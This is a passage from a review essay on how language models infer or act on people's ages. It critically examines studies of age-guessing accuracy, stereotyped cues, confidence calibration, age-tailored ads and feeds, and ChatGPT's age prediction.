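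The results for age were mixed. In conversations that combined age cues with race cues, removing the age direction moved Mistral 7B's recommendations away from those prompted by age. Removing it had no effect on the same measure when the other cues were about gender. In Llama 3 8B, removing the age direction didn't reduce the share of films linked to the cued age group, but it did reduce the share linked to the user's apparent race or gender. A model may therefore store information about age in more than one direction, and some of those directions may overlap with other traits.

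Yan and colleagues also note that they can't tell whether the information was removed or only hidden, because they measured only what the models recommended. They didn't test whether a probe could still detect the user's age afterwards. They add that removal isn't always desirable, since a model that recognises a child can recommend suitable films.

### Letting users correct the guess

Replacing the model's estimate of a user's age requires someone to know the right age, and the user usually does. Chen and colleagues built their probes into TalkTuner, a dashboard beside the chatbot that shows the model's current estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socio-economic status. Users can correct an estimate, and the system then steers the model and rewrites its answer.

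To steer the model, Chen and colleagues trained separate "control" probes on the last word of the user's message. They asked the model 30 questions whose answers might depend on age, steering it first towards "older adult" and then towards "adolescent". GPT-4 correctly identified which answer was which for all 30 questions, compared with 27 when they steered with the original probes. The best direction for reading the model's estimate of a user's age is therefore not necessarily the best for changing that estimate.

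The researchers then tested TalkTuner with 19 people. After six messages, its readings were correct 78% of the time on average across age, gender and education. This average is weak evidence that TalkTuner can infer age, because 17 of the participants were between 18 and 34 and the "adult" category ran from 18 to 64. A dashboard that always displayed "adult" would have been right about the age of at least those 17. With at most two participants over 34, the study also can't show how well the dashboard works for older users.

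Five participants were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's assumptions about them, but many participants valued being able to change them. One said, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it". Changing an assumption could also expose unwanted effects. When the researchers set a user's socio-economic status to low, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before.

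*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes a more ambitious version called Latent Mirror, which would let users ask what a model had inferred from months of conversations, see which internal features the answer was based on, and suppress an assumption they disliked. It is only a proposal, and only a company with access to the model's activations could offer it. It also relies on users to object, but when a model guesses the audience of an ad, the people it misplaces aren't part of the conversation.

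## Age guesses tested on people whose age is known

The climate-advertisement audit could score its guesses only against the people who happened to see an ad, and only six of its ads had reached seniors alone. Tests on individuals can instead score each guess against the person's own age, which researchers can ask for. Researchers ran such tests on human judges years before they ran them on language models, and the human judges also tended to underestimate older people's ages.

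### Human judges and the age of Twitter users

Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014), in *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, built an online game in which players guessed the age and gender of 200 Dutch Twitter users. Players saw 20 to 40 tweets from each user, with names swapped for similar ones, and learned the correct age after each guess. The game produced 41,989 usable guesses, or about 210 per user. Annotators worked out the users' ages from their Twitter, Facebook and LinkedIn profiles, so a few of the ages treated as correct may be wrong.

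Players who made at least seven guesses were off by 5.8 years on average. They overestimated the ages of the youngest users and underestimated the ages of everyone past their late twenties, with larger underestimates for older users. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to adults' writing converging on standard language in mid-career. They had too few retired users to check whether the pattern continues after retirement.

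Some of this pattern would appear without any stereotype. Judges who aren't sure of someone's age can reduce their expected error by guessing closer to the average, which makes their guesses too high for young people and too low for old people. In the Dutch game, 121 of the 200 users were under 20 and only 32 were 40 or over, and players could learn this from the feedback. Guessing young was therefore partly a sensible response to the sample.

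*Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text* (Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues, 2016) examined what misled people. It used 826 Twitter users who had given their year of birth in a survey. For each user, nine American crowd workers read 20 tweets, guessed an age and rated their own confidence. A single guess was off by 7.3 years on average, compared with 8.6 years for always guessing the sample's average age.

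Averaging the nine guesses reduced the error to 6.1 years, but the averages were still too low for older users. Averaging removes the errors that differ between judges but not the ones they share. This should also apply to asking a language model the same question many times.

The researchers then adjusted for real age and looked for words that still correlated with older or younger guesses. Words about politicians, such as "Clinton" and "Obama", correlated 0.23 with a user's real age and 0.29 with the guessed age. The workers were right that older users wrote more about politics, but they relied on it too much. Golf misled them more, because it correlated 0.28 with guessed age but had no significant correlation with real age. The workers also guessed older ages for users who wrote longer words, such as "regarding" and "upcoming", so style misled them as well as topic.

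### Accounts on X and histories of Facebook ads

*Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest accuracy for age in the model studies. The researchers gave two OpenAI models that can browse the web, GPT-4o and o3, only the usernames of 1,384 people on X (formerly Twitter) who had stated their ages in a 2018 survey. With the prompt the researchers chose for their main results, o3 named the right age group 90% of the time and GPT-4o 72%. With other wordings, accuracy ranged from 69% to 89% for o3 and from 58% to 83% for GPT-4o.

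These figures are hard to interpret because one of the four age groups ran from 25 to 64. The median age in the original survey sample was 33, so that group was probably by far the largest. If it held 85% of the participants, a program that always answered "adult" would score 85%. Alizadeh and colleagues compare their results with random guessing among four options, which is much easier to beat. The participants had also given their ages about seven years before the models were tested on their accounts, so someone who was 20 in 2018 had since moved from "youth" to "adult". The paper describes no adjustment for this.

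The same paper includes a small test with more even age groups. The researchers created 48 fake X accounts, divided equally among the four groups, and filled them with posts GPT-4o had written for each persona. X suspended 21 of the accounts. On the rest, GPT-4o was right about age 45% of the time and o3 was right 31% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing. Accuracy was lower than in the survey probably in part because the accounts were new and had few posts, and the lack of a dominant age group should also explain some of the drop. The models also gave an age for the suspended accounts, where they could see only a name and a picture.

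In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026) inferred people's ages from the ads they had seen, a task closer to the climate audit. Volunteers in Australia installed a browser plugin that recorded their Facebook ads and filled in a questionnaire about themselves. The final data covers 891 people and more than 435,000 ad views between 2021 and 2023. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described each ad in words, guessed the viewer's age from each browsing session, and then made a final guess from its notes on all of that person's sessions. The researchers were worried about privacy because a malicious browser extension could do the same without the user noticing.

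The seven age brackets ran from 18–24 to 75 and over. The table gives the average error, meaning how many brackets off the guesses were. The row for "always 45–54" is calculated from the participants' published ages.

| Guesser | Evidence | Accuracy | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | All of a person's sessions | 41.2% | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | One session | 20.4% | 1.64 |
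| GPT-4o | One session (sample of 100) | 36.0% | 1.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | One session (sample of 100) | 30.0% | 1.15 |
| Six human annotators | One session (sample of 100) | 21.8% | 1.58 |
| Always "25–34" | None | 20.8% | 2.04 |
| Always "45–54" | None | 12.7% | 1.63 |

A person's full ad history contains evidence of their age. Given that history, Gemini 2.0 Flash guessed the right age bracket twice as often as a baseline that always guessed the largest bracket, and its average error was about half that of a baseline that always guessed the middle one.

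The model could infer very little about a person's age from a single session, which contained about seven ads on average. Its guesses were off by an average of 1.64 age brackets, about the same as always answering "45–54". Chen and colleagues describe this error as a sign of a robust signal because random guesses would be off by 2.29 brackets. The human annotators also barely improved on always answering "45–54". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, but the comparison with people is uneven because the annotators looked at the ads' images, while the models read Gemini's written descriptions.

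If seven ads reveal so little about a viewer's age, one ad should normally reveal even less. The climate audit probably reached 86% accuracy on single ads largely because it kept only the rare ads that had reached just one age group.

Neither study published results by age group. Alizadeh and colleagues broke theirs down by gender and politics, and Chen and colleagues reported only totals. We therefore can't tell whether the models did worse on older people, even though 210 of the Australian participants were 65 or over. Anyone with the original data could check this quickly.

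### ChatGPT users over 45

Zaman and Garimella report results by age group for chatbot users. They took the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and removed the messages in which users had stated their age or other personal traits. They then asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to place each user in one of four age brackets. The model had to give a short explanation and then choose a bracket.

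| True age | Users | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 389 | 69% | 60% |
| 25–34 | 424 | 51% | 53% |
| 35–44 | 185 | 35% | 36% |
| 45 and over | 59 | 0% | 0% |

Recall fell with each older age bracket, and the model correctly placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. This is much firmer evidence than two correct answers out of six ads, because the 95% Wilson interval for recall runs only from zero to about 6%. The published rates also imply that the model answered "45+" for at most about 40 people and was wrong each time.

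Overall, the model placed about 52% of users in the correct age group, compared with 40% if it had always answered "25–34". A conventional classifier did nearly as well, with a weighted F1 score of 0.48 to the model's 0.51. For users whose age the model eventually got right and kept right, it typically needed 70% of their history to settle on the answer, compared with 5% for gender and country.

Zaman and Garimella read 200 of the model's explanations for its age guesses and found that it treated contemporary interests as a sign of youth. For example, it placed users over 45 in younger brackets when they discussed 3D modelling software. This resembles the climate errors, except that the topic cue is technology rather than activism.

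However, an accurate guesser could also have missed most of these users. Only 6% of the sample was 45 or over, and if their messages were mostly about work and software, a younger bracket would usually be the best forced choice. The researchers recruited through a crowdworking site and note that their participants were younger and more comfortable with technology than the general population. The older people in such a sample are likely to be unusual for their age, so their ages are hard to guess with any method that relies on what is typical.

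### Three exam answers

Lee's study of the three exam answers has far fewer writers but much more control over the models' input. The answers came from an extra-credit question on a community college biology final: "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The 17-year-old wrote that happiness has many interpretations and ended with "I am unsure if I am happy". The 28-year-old wrote that happiness comes from within and listed what she had, including a roof, a full belly and a car. The 45-year-old wanted season tickets for a hockey team.

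Lee chose these texts because, contrary to expectations, the youngest writer gave the most formal answer and the oldest gave the most casual. The texts can show that models make a certain mistake, but not how often it happens in ordinary writing.

The signed originals have been lost, so nobody can check the texts or ages against them. The study also had no formal ethics review and no documented consent for research use. Lee is now asking the writers for permission and has promised to withdraw the text of anyone who refuses, so a single refusal would remove a third of the evidence.

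Over three days in July 2026, Lee ran 1,081 sessions with six models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 from the Chinese company of that name, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and older GPT-4o. Each session showed a model all three answers, in one of six conditions:

- **Blind:** the answers came with no information about their source.
- **Institutional label:** the prompt said that they came from "a community-college biology final".
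- **Neutral label:** the prompt said that they came from "a written survey".
- **Audience reminder:** one extra sentence asked the model to consider that writers adapt their style to their readers, as a student does for a teacher.
- **Open estimate:** the model estimated each writer's age without seeing any labels.
- **Probabilities:** the model gave a percentage for each of the three labels instead of choosing one.

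In every condition except the open one, the labels were a 17-year-old male, a 28-year-old female and a 45-year-old male. When choosing, the models had to use each label once. Of the six possible assignments, one gets all three answers right, three get exactly one right and two get none right, so random guessing averages one correct answer per session, or 33%.

| Model | Correct matches, blind | Teenager's answer misattributed, blind | Open estimate close to 17 |
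|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 8% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 29% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 50% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 81% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 81% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 90% | 0% |

The three weakest models scored about as well as a random guesser, but at least one of them, GPT-4o, was following a rule that led it to wrong answers. It got every answer wrong in 24 of 42 sessions, compared with about 14 expected by chance.

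One such rule is that formal, hedged writing comes from an adult. The models' stated reasons, such as emotional maturity, fit this rule. But the matching task can't show whether they used it, because a mistake about one answer forces a mistake about another. A model that took the hockey fan for a teenager had to give the real teenager an adult label, whatever it thought of his prose. DeepSeek V4 later described something like this, saying it had treated enthusiasm for sport and a grammatical slip as signs of adolescence. Sport is a topic cue, so topic and style may have pushed the models towards the same wrong answer.

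The weakest models most often attributed the teenager's answer to the 28-year-old woman. Because Lee's labels combine age with gender, some of these errors may also come from associating women with more reflective writing about feelings.

The open estimates reduce both problems because the models gave each answer its own age instead of sharing out a set of labels. In 42 sessions each, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 never guessed within three years of 17 or gave a range that included it. The formal style alone was therefore probably enough to mislead them.

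The test is strict, since an estimate of 21 would count as wrong, and the Dutch players were off by nearly six years on average (though by less for teenagers). Lee reports how often the models came close, but not how far off they were when they missed. But strict scoring alone can't explain Claude Fable 5's drop from 92% to 26% on the same text, and someone reading an anonymous post has no list of labels to choose from.

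Writing style carries some information about age. Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)Fair Mistakes on Social Media*, trained simple classifiers to match Reddit comments to their authors, mainly by writing style. The classifiers were equally accurate for people born around 1970 and around 2000. But when the researchers removed the true author from the list, forcing a wrong choice, the classifiers tended to pick someone from the same demographic group. The study covered age, gender and native language, and subject matter may account for part of the effect. If the effect holds for age, a model that uses style as evidence will often be right about age but will be wrong about people like Lee's teenager.

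Lee did not give the task to people, so we don't know whether people would have done better. They might have made the same mistake, since in the Twitter studies the Dutch players overestimated young users' ages and the American workers associated longer words with older users.

### What one sentence of context changed

This table shows the share of correct matches when Lee added a label or a reminder to the prompt.

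| Model | Blind | Institutional label | Neutral label | Audience reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 69% | 94% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 61% | 64% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 54% | 67% | 84% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 33% | 31% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 29% | 46% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 21% | 30% | 18% |

The best model performed much worse when given the institutional label, even though the label was true. Lee's significance test wrongly treats the three answers in a session as independent, but the drop remains significant when we count whole sessions. Claude Fable 5 matched all three answers in 33 of 36 blind sessions, and its score with the label implies that it did so in at most 25 of 36 labeled sessions. Even with 25, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.035.

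It is hard to see why the label hurt. The prompt already included the fact that one of the three writers was 17, so it should not have mattered that community colleges have many adult students. If anything, the label should have helped, because anyone might write formally in an exam. Lee suggests that the model treated a fact about the setting as a fact about the people in it, but did not test this.

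The audience reminder had the opposite effect, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 63% to 84%. Claude Fable 5, which had little room to improve, got all 72 answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro also improved, but by too little to rule out chance. The three weakest models showed no detectable change. Lee concludes that a prompt can bring out an ability a model already has but can't create one.

That may be right, but the reminder was also close to a hint, because its example of a student writing for a teacher describes exactly what had happened with the misleading text. To use such a reminder on other writing, someone would have to know in advance which way the style was likely to mislead. Lee did not test the reminder on texts where the formal writer really was the oldest, and it could have caused errors there.

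GPT-5.6 Sol also declined to answer in 15 sessions, 12 of them with the institutional label. In some of these, its response was that a writer's age or gender can't be reliably inferred from an anonymous sample. That is a sensible response to three short texts, and neither GPT-4o nor DeepSeek V4 ever gave it.

### Why stated confidence was a poor warning

In every matching session, the models also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. If those ratings were informative, a user could accept the confident guesses and check the rest. The table compares the ratings with the models' accuracy. A correlation above zero means that a model was, on average, more confident when it was right. The correlations cover the blind, label and reminder conditions together.

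| Model | Mean confidence, blind | Correct, blind | Correlation between confidence and being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 94% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 76% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 63% | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Grok 4.5 | 73% | 35% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 25% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88% | 23% | +0.02 (not significant) |

DeepSeek V4 was the most confident model and the least accurate, while Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate and among the least confident. Confidence ratings were hardly more useful for comparing guesses from the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly, but its ratings didn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were slightly more confident when they were wrong, so sending their least confident guesses to a human reviewer would have been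 a poor way to catch their errors.

Part of the reason is that the ratings barely varied. DeepSeek V4's typically stayed within about five points of 88, whatever the text. Another reason is that a misleading cue increases both a model's error and its confidence. If a model believes that formal writing comes from adults, a very formal answer from a teenager will make it guess too high an age with more confidence.

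The negative correlations may not hold for other texts. With only three answers, they mostly reflect whether a model happened to be more confident about the ones it got wrong. Lee also picked the texts because they were misleading. In a more typical set, strong cues would more often be correct, so confidence might be a better guide to accuracy.

Human judges were only a little better at knowing when they were wrong. In the study by Flekova and colleagues, workers who felt more confident made smaller errors, but the correlation between confidence and error was just −0.11 for individual guesses. Workers felt most confident about users who wrote about school, students, teachers and college, but these words had no significant correlation with age in that sample, perhaps because teachers and parents use them too.

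Asking the models for probabilities didn't solve the problem either. DeepSeek V4 gave the correct label an average probability of 25%, less than the 33% it would have given by treating all three labels as equally likely. Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o averaged 31% and 34%. Claude Fable 5 ranked the correct label first 99% of the time but gave it an average probability of only 59%. Probabilities can show that a model is unsure, but someone would need to check them against many known ages before trusting them.

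### Explanations given after the answer was revealed

After the matching sessions in the blind, institutional and reminder conditions, Lee told the model the correct labels and asked why it had made its original choices. A program searched the 603 explanations for certain words. DeepSeek V4, the least accurate model in the blind condition, used "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model, and opened 108 of the 114 by thanking the user.

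DeepSeek V4's self-criticism could not have improved its other answers, because each session started with no memory of earlier ones. The model also gave its explanations after learning the true ages. Anyone who knows that a teenager gave the formal answer and a 45-year-old gave the hockey answer can see which stereotype would cause a mistake, but noticing it while guessing is much harder.

How often a model mentions stereotypes seems to depend more on how it talks about its errors than on how many it makes. Claude Fable 5 usually had nothing to explain, but GPT-4o was wrong about as often as DeepSeek V4 and mentioned stereotypes in only 2 of 114 explanations. Counting the word is also a crude measure, because it doesn't distinguish admissions of stereotyping from other uses of the word.

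Lee proposes showing a model the same answers again in the same session, but in a new order, to see whether its diagnosis changes its guesses. With these three texts, that would mostly test recall of the labels the model has just seen. Three new answers by writers of known age would be a better test.

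## What happens when the guesses are used: messages, ads, feeds and age checks

Misplacing a 70-year-old in a research dataset does that person no harm. A link between age and subject starts to matter when someone acts on it, as in these four uses:

| Use | Input | Decision | Who bears the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing messages | A stated age group | What to say, and in what tone | Readers who are unusual for their age |
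| Delivering ads | An ad's text and image | Which users see it | People the advertiser wanted to reach but didn't |
| Ranking posts | The text of many posts | Which posts people see | Authors whose posts the model passes over |
| Checking ages | Account data, including general topics | Whether to apply protections for teenagers | Adults treated as teenagers, and teenagers treated as adults |

Only age checks explicitly guess a person's age. A model that writes a message uses an age the user has stated, and a system that delivers ads or ranks posts can favour an age group without identifying it. Researchers have measured ad delivery on a real platform but have studied messages and feeds only in simulations. Most of what the public knows about errors in age checks comes from complaints.

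### Messages written for an age group

Asking a model to write for an age group is the reverse of asking it to guess an audience's age, because the user names the age and the model guesses what people of that age want to hear. As with a forced choice, the result can suit typical members of the group but not the rest. If the model picks the single most popular theme for people over 65, it will use that theme for all of them, even if most would have preferred something else.

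Islam asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 for 50-word messages that promoted either fossil fuels or clean energy. In the "standalone" setting, the prompt gave only the position to promote, the reader's gender and one of the audit's four age groups. Each model wrote 16 messages, four per age group. In the "context-rich" setting, the prompt also named an American region and a theme, such as patriotism or human health. Each model wrote 440 of these messages, 110 per age group.

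For the standalone messages, Islam measured word choice with twelve lists of words linked to age stereotypes, such as warmth, energy and competence. Each list and age group has an odds ratio:

odds ratio = [(a + 1) / (b + 1)] / [(c + 1) / (d + 1)]

In the messages for one age group, a is the number of words from the list and b is the number from the other eleven lists. c and d are the corresponding counts for the other three age groups combined, and adding 1 avoids dividing by zero. A ratio above 1 should mean that the model used words from the list more for this group than for the others.

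| Words | Model | 18–24 | 25–44 | 45–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | GPT-4o | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.91 | 0.73 |
| Energy | Llama 3.3 | 3.71 | 0.44 | 1.56 | 1.41 |
| Energy | Mistral Large 2.1 | 18.74 | 3.49 | 3.08 | 1.26 |
| Warmth | GPT-4o | 1.54 | 4.50 | 12.12 | 6.27 |
| Warmth | Llama 3.3 | 2.79 | 4.35 | 10.47 | 6.31 |
| Warmth | Mistral Large 2.1 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 6.99 | 3.41 |
| Competence | GPT-4o | 2.25 | 2.01 | 1.97 | 5.04 |
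| Competence | Llama 3.3 | 1.44 | 3.94 | 0.49 | 2.60 |
| Competence | Mistral Large 2.1 | 0.54 | 3.36 | 4.61 | 2.19 |

All three models' energy scores were highest for the youngest group. Their warmth scores were highest for people aged 45 to 64, although the paper's text gives seniors as the highest group. The paper also concludes that the models portrayed younger people as more competent, but no model's competence score was highest for the youngest group, and GPT-4o's was highest for seniors.

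The ratios can't all be right. Every warmth ratio is above 1, which would mean that each age group got warmer messages than the other three combined. GPT-4o's ratios for words suggesting coldness are below 0.04 for all four groups, which is also impossible. The ratios are at best a rough ranking, and each one describes only four short messages.

The word lists also suit this subject badly. The energy list includes "young" and any word that starts with "power", while the warmth list includes words that start with "support" or "secur". One message for senior men had a sentence that began "Support oil, gas, and coal for reliable, affordable power". It counts as expressing both warmth and energy under these lists, but almost any message in favour of oil would use such words.

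The context-rich messages give firmer evidence of differences in style. A classifier rated messages for young adults as less formal than those for seniors, by about 7 points out of 100 for GPT-4o's messages and 11 for Mistral's. Llama's messages for young adults were also less formal. Among Llama's messages about the economy, a second classifier found more optimism in those for young adults (an average score of 0.27, against 0.17 for seniors) and more caring in those for seniors (0.41, against 0.26 for young adults).

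The most distinctive words were often predictable. Mistral's included "campus" and "changemaker" for young adults, and "grandkid" and "wisdom" for seniors. But one of its messages for senior men ended with "Call your reps", and o1-preview had taken a very similar request in the Schrader ad as a sign of a young audience.

Islam measured persuasive wording with an index that adds three parts:

index = (strong − weak) / (strong + weak) + (certain − hedged) / (certain + hedged) + 0.1 × commands

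The "strong" and "weak" measures count verbs that portray someone as more or less in control, and the "certain" and "hedged" measures count words such as "will" and "might". GPT-4o scored lowest for seniors (0.34) and highest for people aged 45 to 64 (0.57). Mistral scored highest for seniors (0.32) and lowest for people aged 45 to 64 (0.10). The paper's conclusion that older people get softer messages therefore doesn't hold for all three models.

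Islam also concludes that the added context amplified the age differences. The study can't show amplification for style or persuasion, because it measured them only in the context-rich messages.

No readers took part, so the study shows that the wording differed but not whether this harmed anyone. Some difference was also to be expected, since a model that wrote the same message for everyone would have ignored the age given in the prompt. Older people could plausibly miss useful information if campaigns sent them messages about family and tradition instead. Model-written ads could also make later audits misleading. If one model writes activist ads for young people and another guesses "young" from activism, the guess will match the targeting even if both models are wrong about what young people want.

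### Ads on Meta's platforms

El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, tested tailored ads on real users of Meta's platforms in the UK. Three models wrote ads for 20 articles from the Guardian, and GPT-4o scored them for persuasiveness, relevance to the audience and faithfulness to the article. The researchers then ran the best ads for a single article, about a difficult trek across Corsica. They used three ways of tailoring an ad:

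- Linguistic tailoring changes the tone or the form of address. The ad for people aged 55 and over began "Fellow adventurers (55+)".
- Conceptual tailoring adds themes from outside the article. The version for older adults recommended the trek to "those who cherish life's challenges".
- Contextual tailoring emphasises parts of the article that might appeal to the group. For older adults, the ad offered an escape from "modern life's hustle".

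In the first experiment, the researchers targeted one group at a time and compared the tailored ads with a general ad and with the image alone. They counted likes, comments, shares and saves as engagement. They also asked 200 other people aged 55 and over which of the four ads with text they liked best and which would appeal most to people like them.

| Ad | Engagement, 18–24 | Engagement, 55+ | Liked best, 55+ | Best for people like me, 55+ |
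|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 24% | 13% | – | – |
| General text | 20% | 19% | 14.5% | 11.0% |
| Linguistic | 26% | 14% | 22.5% | 37.5% |
| Conceptual | 22% | 20% | 28.5% | 23.5% |
| Contextual | 21% | 19% | 17.5% | 15.5% |

In the paper's regression, no form of tailoring significantly raised engagement, and the only significant negative effect was from linguistic tailoring among older adults. Older people in the survey chose the linguistically tailored version more than any other version for their peers, but chose it less often for themselves. They may therefore hold age stereotypes about their own group that don't describe them as individuals.

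The negative effect is not clear-cut. Among older adults, the linguistic ad did worse than the general ad but slightly better than the image alone, which is the regression's baseline. The regression also seems to pool all four tests, since its 12,586 observations nearly match their combined reach of 12,720. If so, the result includes older people who saw ads written for men or women. Meta also chose which users saw each version, so the versions may have reached different kinds of people. And one ad that opens with "(55+)" can't represent every way of addressing older readers.

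El Fraihi and colleagues then ran the ads with no targeting to see whom Meta would show them to. They ran 30 identical copies of each ad for 12 hours and again used the image alone as the baseline. The table shows the share of viewers who belonged to the intended age group.

| Text | Ads for ages 18–24 | Ads for ages 55+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| Linguistic | 41.1% | 8.1% |
| Conceptual | 45.7% | 7.9% |
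| Contextual | 49.1% | 14.7% |

Contextual tailoring raised the share of young viewers by 8 percentage points, and linguistic tailoring for women raised the share of women by about as much. The paper's abstract reports these shifts as "up to 8%". No version significantly raised the share of older adults, and two of the three lowered it by about six percentage points, a relative drop of more than 40%. The number of older viewers also fell, from roughly 530 to 390, even though the tailored ads reached more people overall.

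El Fraihi and colleagues conclude that tailoring can backfire when the platform doesn't associate the content with the intended group. That may be right, but the delivery experiment didn't include the general ad. Any text about a gruelling trek might have reduced the share of older viewers, even one the model hadn't tailored to them. Stating the age doesn't fully explain the drop, because the conceptual ad didn't mention age and lost just as many older viewers.

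In the experiment, fewer older people saw two of the ads written for them. The loss was small, because all they missed was a travel article. A similar drop for ads about jobs or vaccines would matter much more. Earlier evidence that Meta's ad delivery skews by age makes such a drop plausible, but this experiment didn't test for it.

### Feeds that favoured older authors

A model that chooses posts for a feed can favour an age group by preferring the subjects that group writes about. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, using 10,000 posts on X from 1,000 people who had stated their ages in a survey. GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each picked 10 posts from batches of 100. The researchers varied the instructions and how much the models could see besides the text.

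When the models were given only the text, their recommendations made authors aged 65 and over more visible. These authors' share of the recommended posts was 3.5 percentage points higher than their share of the posts not recommended. For authors aged 25 to 34, the share of recommended posts was 2.7 points lower.

Much of this could come from a preference for news. When the prompt said only "Rank these posts", the share of posts about news and social concerns was 27.6 percentage points higher among recommended posts than among the rest. Such posts made up 48.7% of posts by the oldest authors, but 15.3% of posts by authors aged 18 to 24. The models could therefore favour older authors without inferring anyone's age.

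Pagan and colleagues compared posts within each batch to check how much of the age differences the content explained. They first predicted the models' choices from the authors' traits alone, then added each post's topic, length, sentiment and style. Most of the differences for authors aged 35 to 44 and 55 to 64 were then no longer significant. The advantage for authors over 65 and the disadvantage for those aged 25 to 34 remained significant in all three models.

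The remaining differences don't show that the models recognised older authors. The analysis sorted posts into only 18 topics, so a post about pension reform and one about a climate march could both count as news. Models may also favour features of older people's writing that the researchers didn't measure.

A separate test suggests that the models couldn't reliably name an author's age from a single post. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini mostly refused to guess authors' traits. Claude usually answered, but its age guesses were no more accurate than always naming the most common age group. A model might still use information about age that it can't report when asked.

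The skew by age depended heavily on the instructions. It was +11.5 points when the researchers asked for posts that would generate debate, but −1.7 points when they asked for posts likely to be popular. Giving the models likes, retweets and follower counts removed part of the older authors' advantage. Also stating each author's age and other traits changed the models' choices very little, so hiding authors' ages from a model wouldn't make its feed neutral.

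A link between age and subject can hurt or help older people, depending on what the model is choosing. In the climate audit, such a link led the model to overlook older audiences. In the feeds, older authors benefited because they wrote more about a subject that the models tended to select. These results count against the simple explanation that models are biased against older people.

The feed experiment disadvantaged authors aged 25 to 34. Only 16 of the 1,000 authors were under 25, so the study provides little evidence about the youngest adults. The experiment was also a simulation, without the personal histories that real feeds use. It selected posts unevenly, and people who write about daily life could plausibly lose readers if platforms ranked posts this way, but the study didn't measure changes in any author's audience.

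### ChatGPT's age checks

In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT to find accounts that probably belong to people under 18. By August, the company was moving every such account it could detect into a separate version of the chatbot, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, lists "general topics you talk about" among the signals the system may use, which also include the times of day when someone uses ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. The launch announcement, *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), mentioned usage patterns and the user's stated age but not topics. That list was not meant to be complete, so topics may or may not have been added later. Neither page explains how much topics affect the prediction.

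If the system wrongly classifies an adult as a teenager, the account stays active, but ChatGPT limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay and some other content, and may restrict some features. This can happen even if the user gave an adult date of birth when signing up, or if ChatGPT had previously treated them as an adult. If the system classifies a teenager as an adult, the teenager doesn't get these protections.

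OpenAI chose to put more of the risk on adults. When the system's estimate of someone's age is uncertain, it defaults to the safer version. OpenAI wrote in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it puts teenagers' safety "ahead of privacy and freedom" when these conflict. It also called the policy "a privacy compromise for adults" in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

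A cautious rule like this can give weak topic cues more influence than they have in a forced choice. Let p be the probability that an account belongs to a minor, and suppose that missing a minor is k times as bad as restricting an adult. The system should then restrict the account whenever:

p > 1 / (k + 1)

If k is 9, for example, the threshold is 10%. An account might have a 5% chance of belonging to a minor before the system looks at topics, and minors might be three times as likely as adults to talk about homework. If the user talks about homework, the odds rise from 5:95 to 15:95, a probability of about 14%. The system would then restrict the account, even though the user is probably an adult, perhaps a parent or teacher, and the system would have answered "adult" if it had been forced to choose.

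These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't said what threshold it uses. The system can also use more than a single topic. In the study of Facebook ad histories, age guesses based on a person's full record were much better than those based on one session, and the same may be true for a long-standing ChatGPT account.

An adult can reverse the decision by choosing to verify their age in the account settings. Persona, an outside company, asks for a live selfie, a government ID or, in some cases, both. It deletes them within seven days and doesn't share them with OpenAI, although OpenAI may receive the user's date of birth. Once Persona confirms that the user is an adult, ChatGPT removes the restrictions and OpenAI stops predicting their age. According to the help page, verification isn't available for every account, but adults moved into the teen version by an updated prediction can verify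 at any time.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that "more than a few" adult subscribers found themselves in the teen version, and that some users objected to providing a selfie to prove their age. This is evidence of a real, if usually reversible, harm, but the article gives no count. It suggests that new accounts, late-night use or questions about subjects that interest teenagers might have caused the errors. The reporter is guessing, because users can't see which signals led to a decision, and no reported case establishes that topics were the cause.

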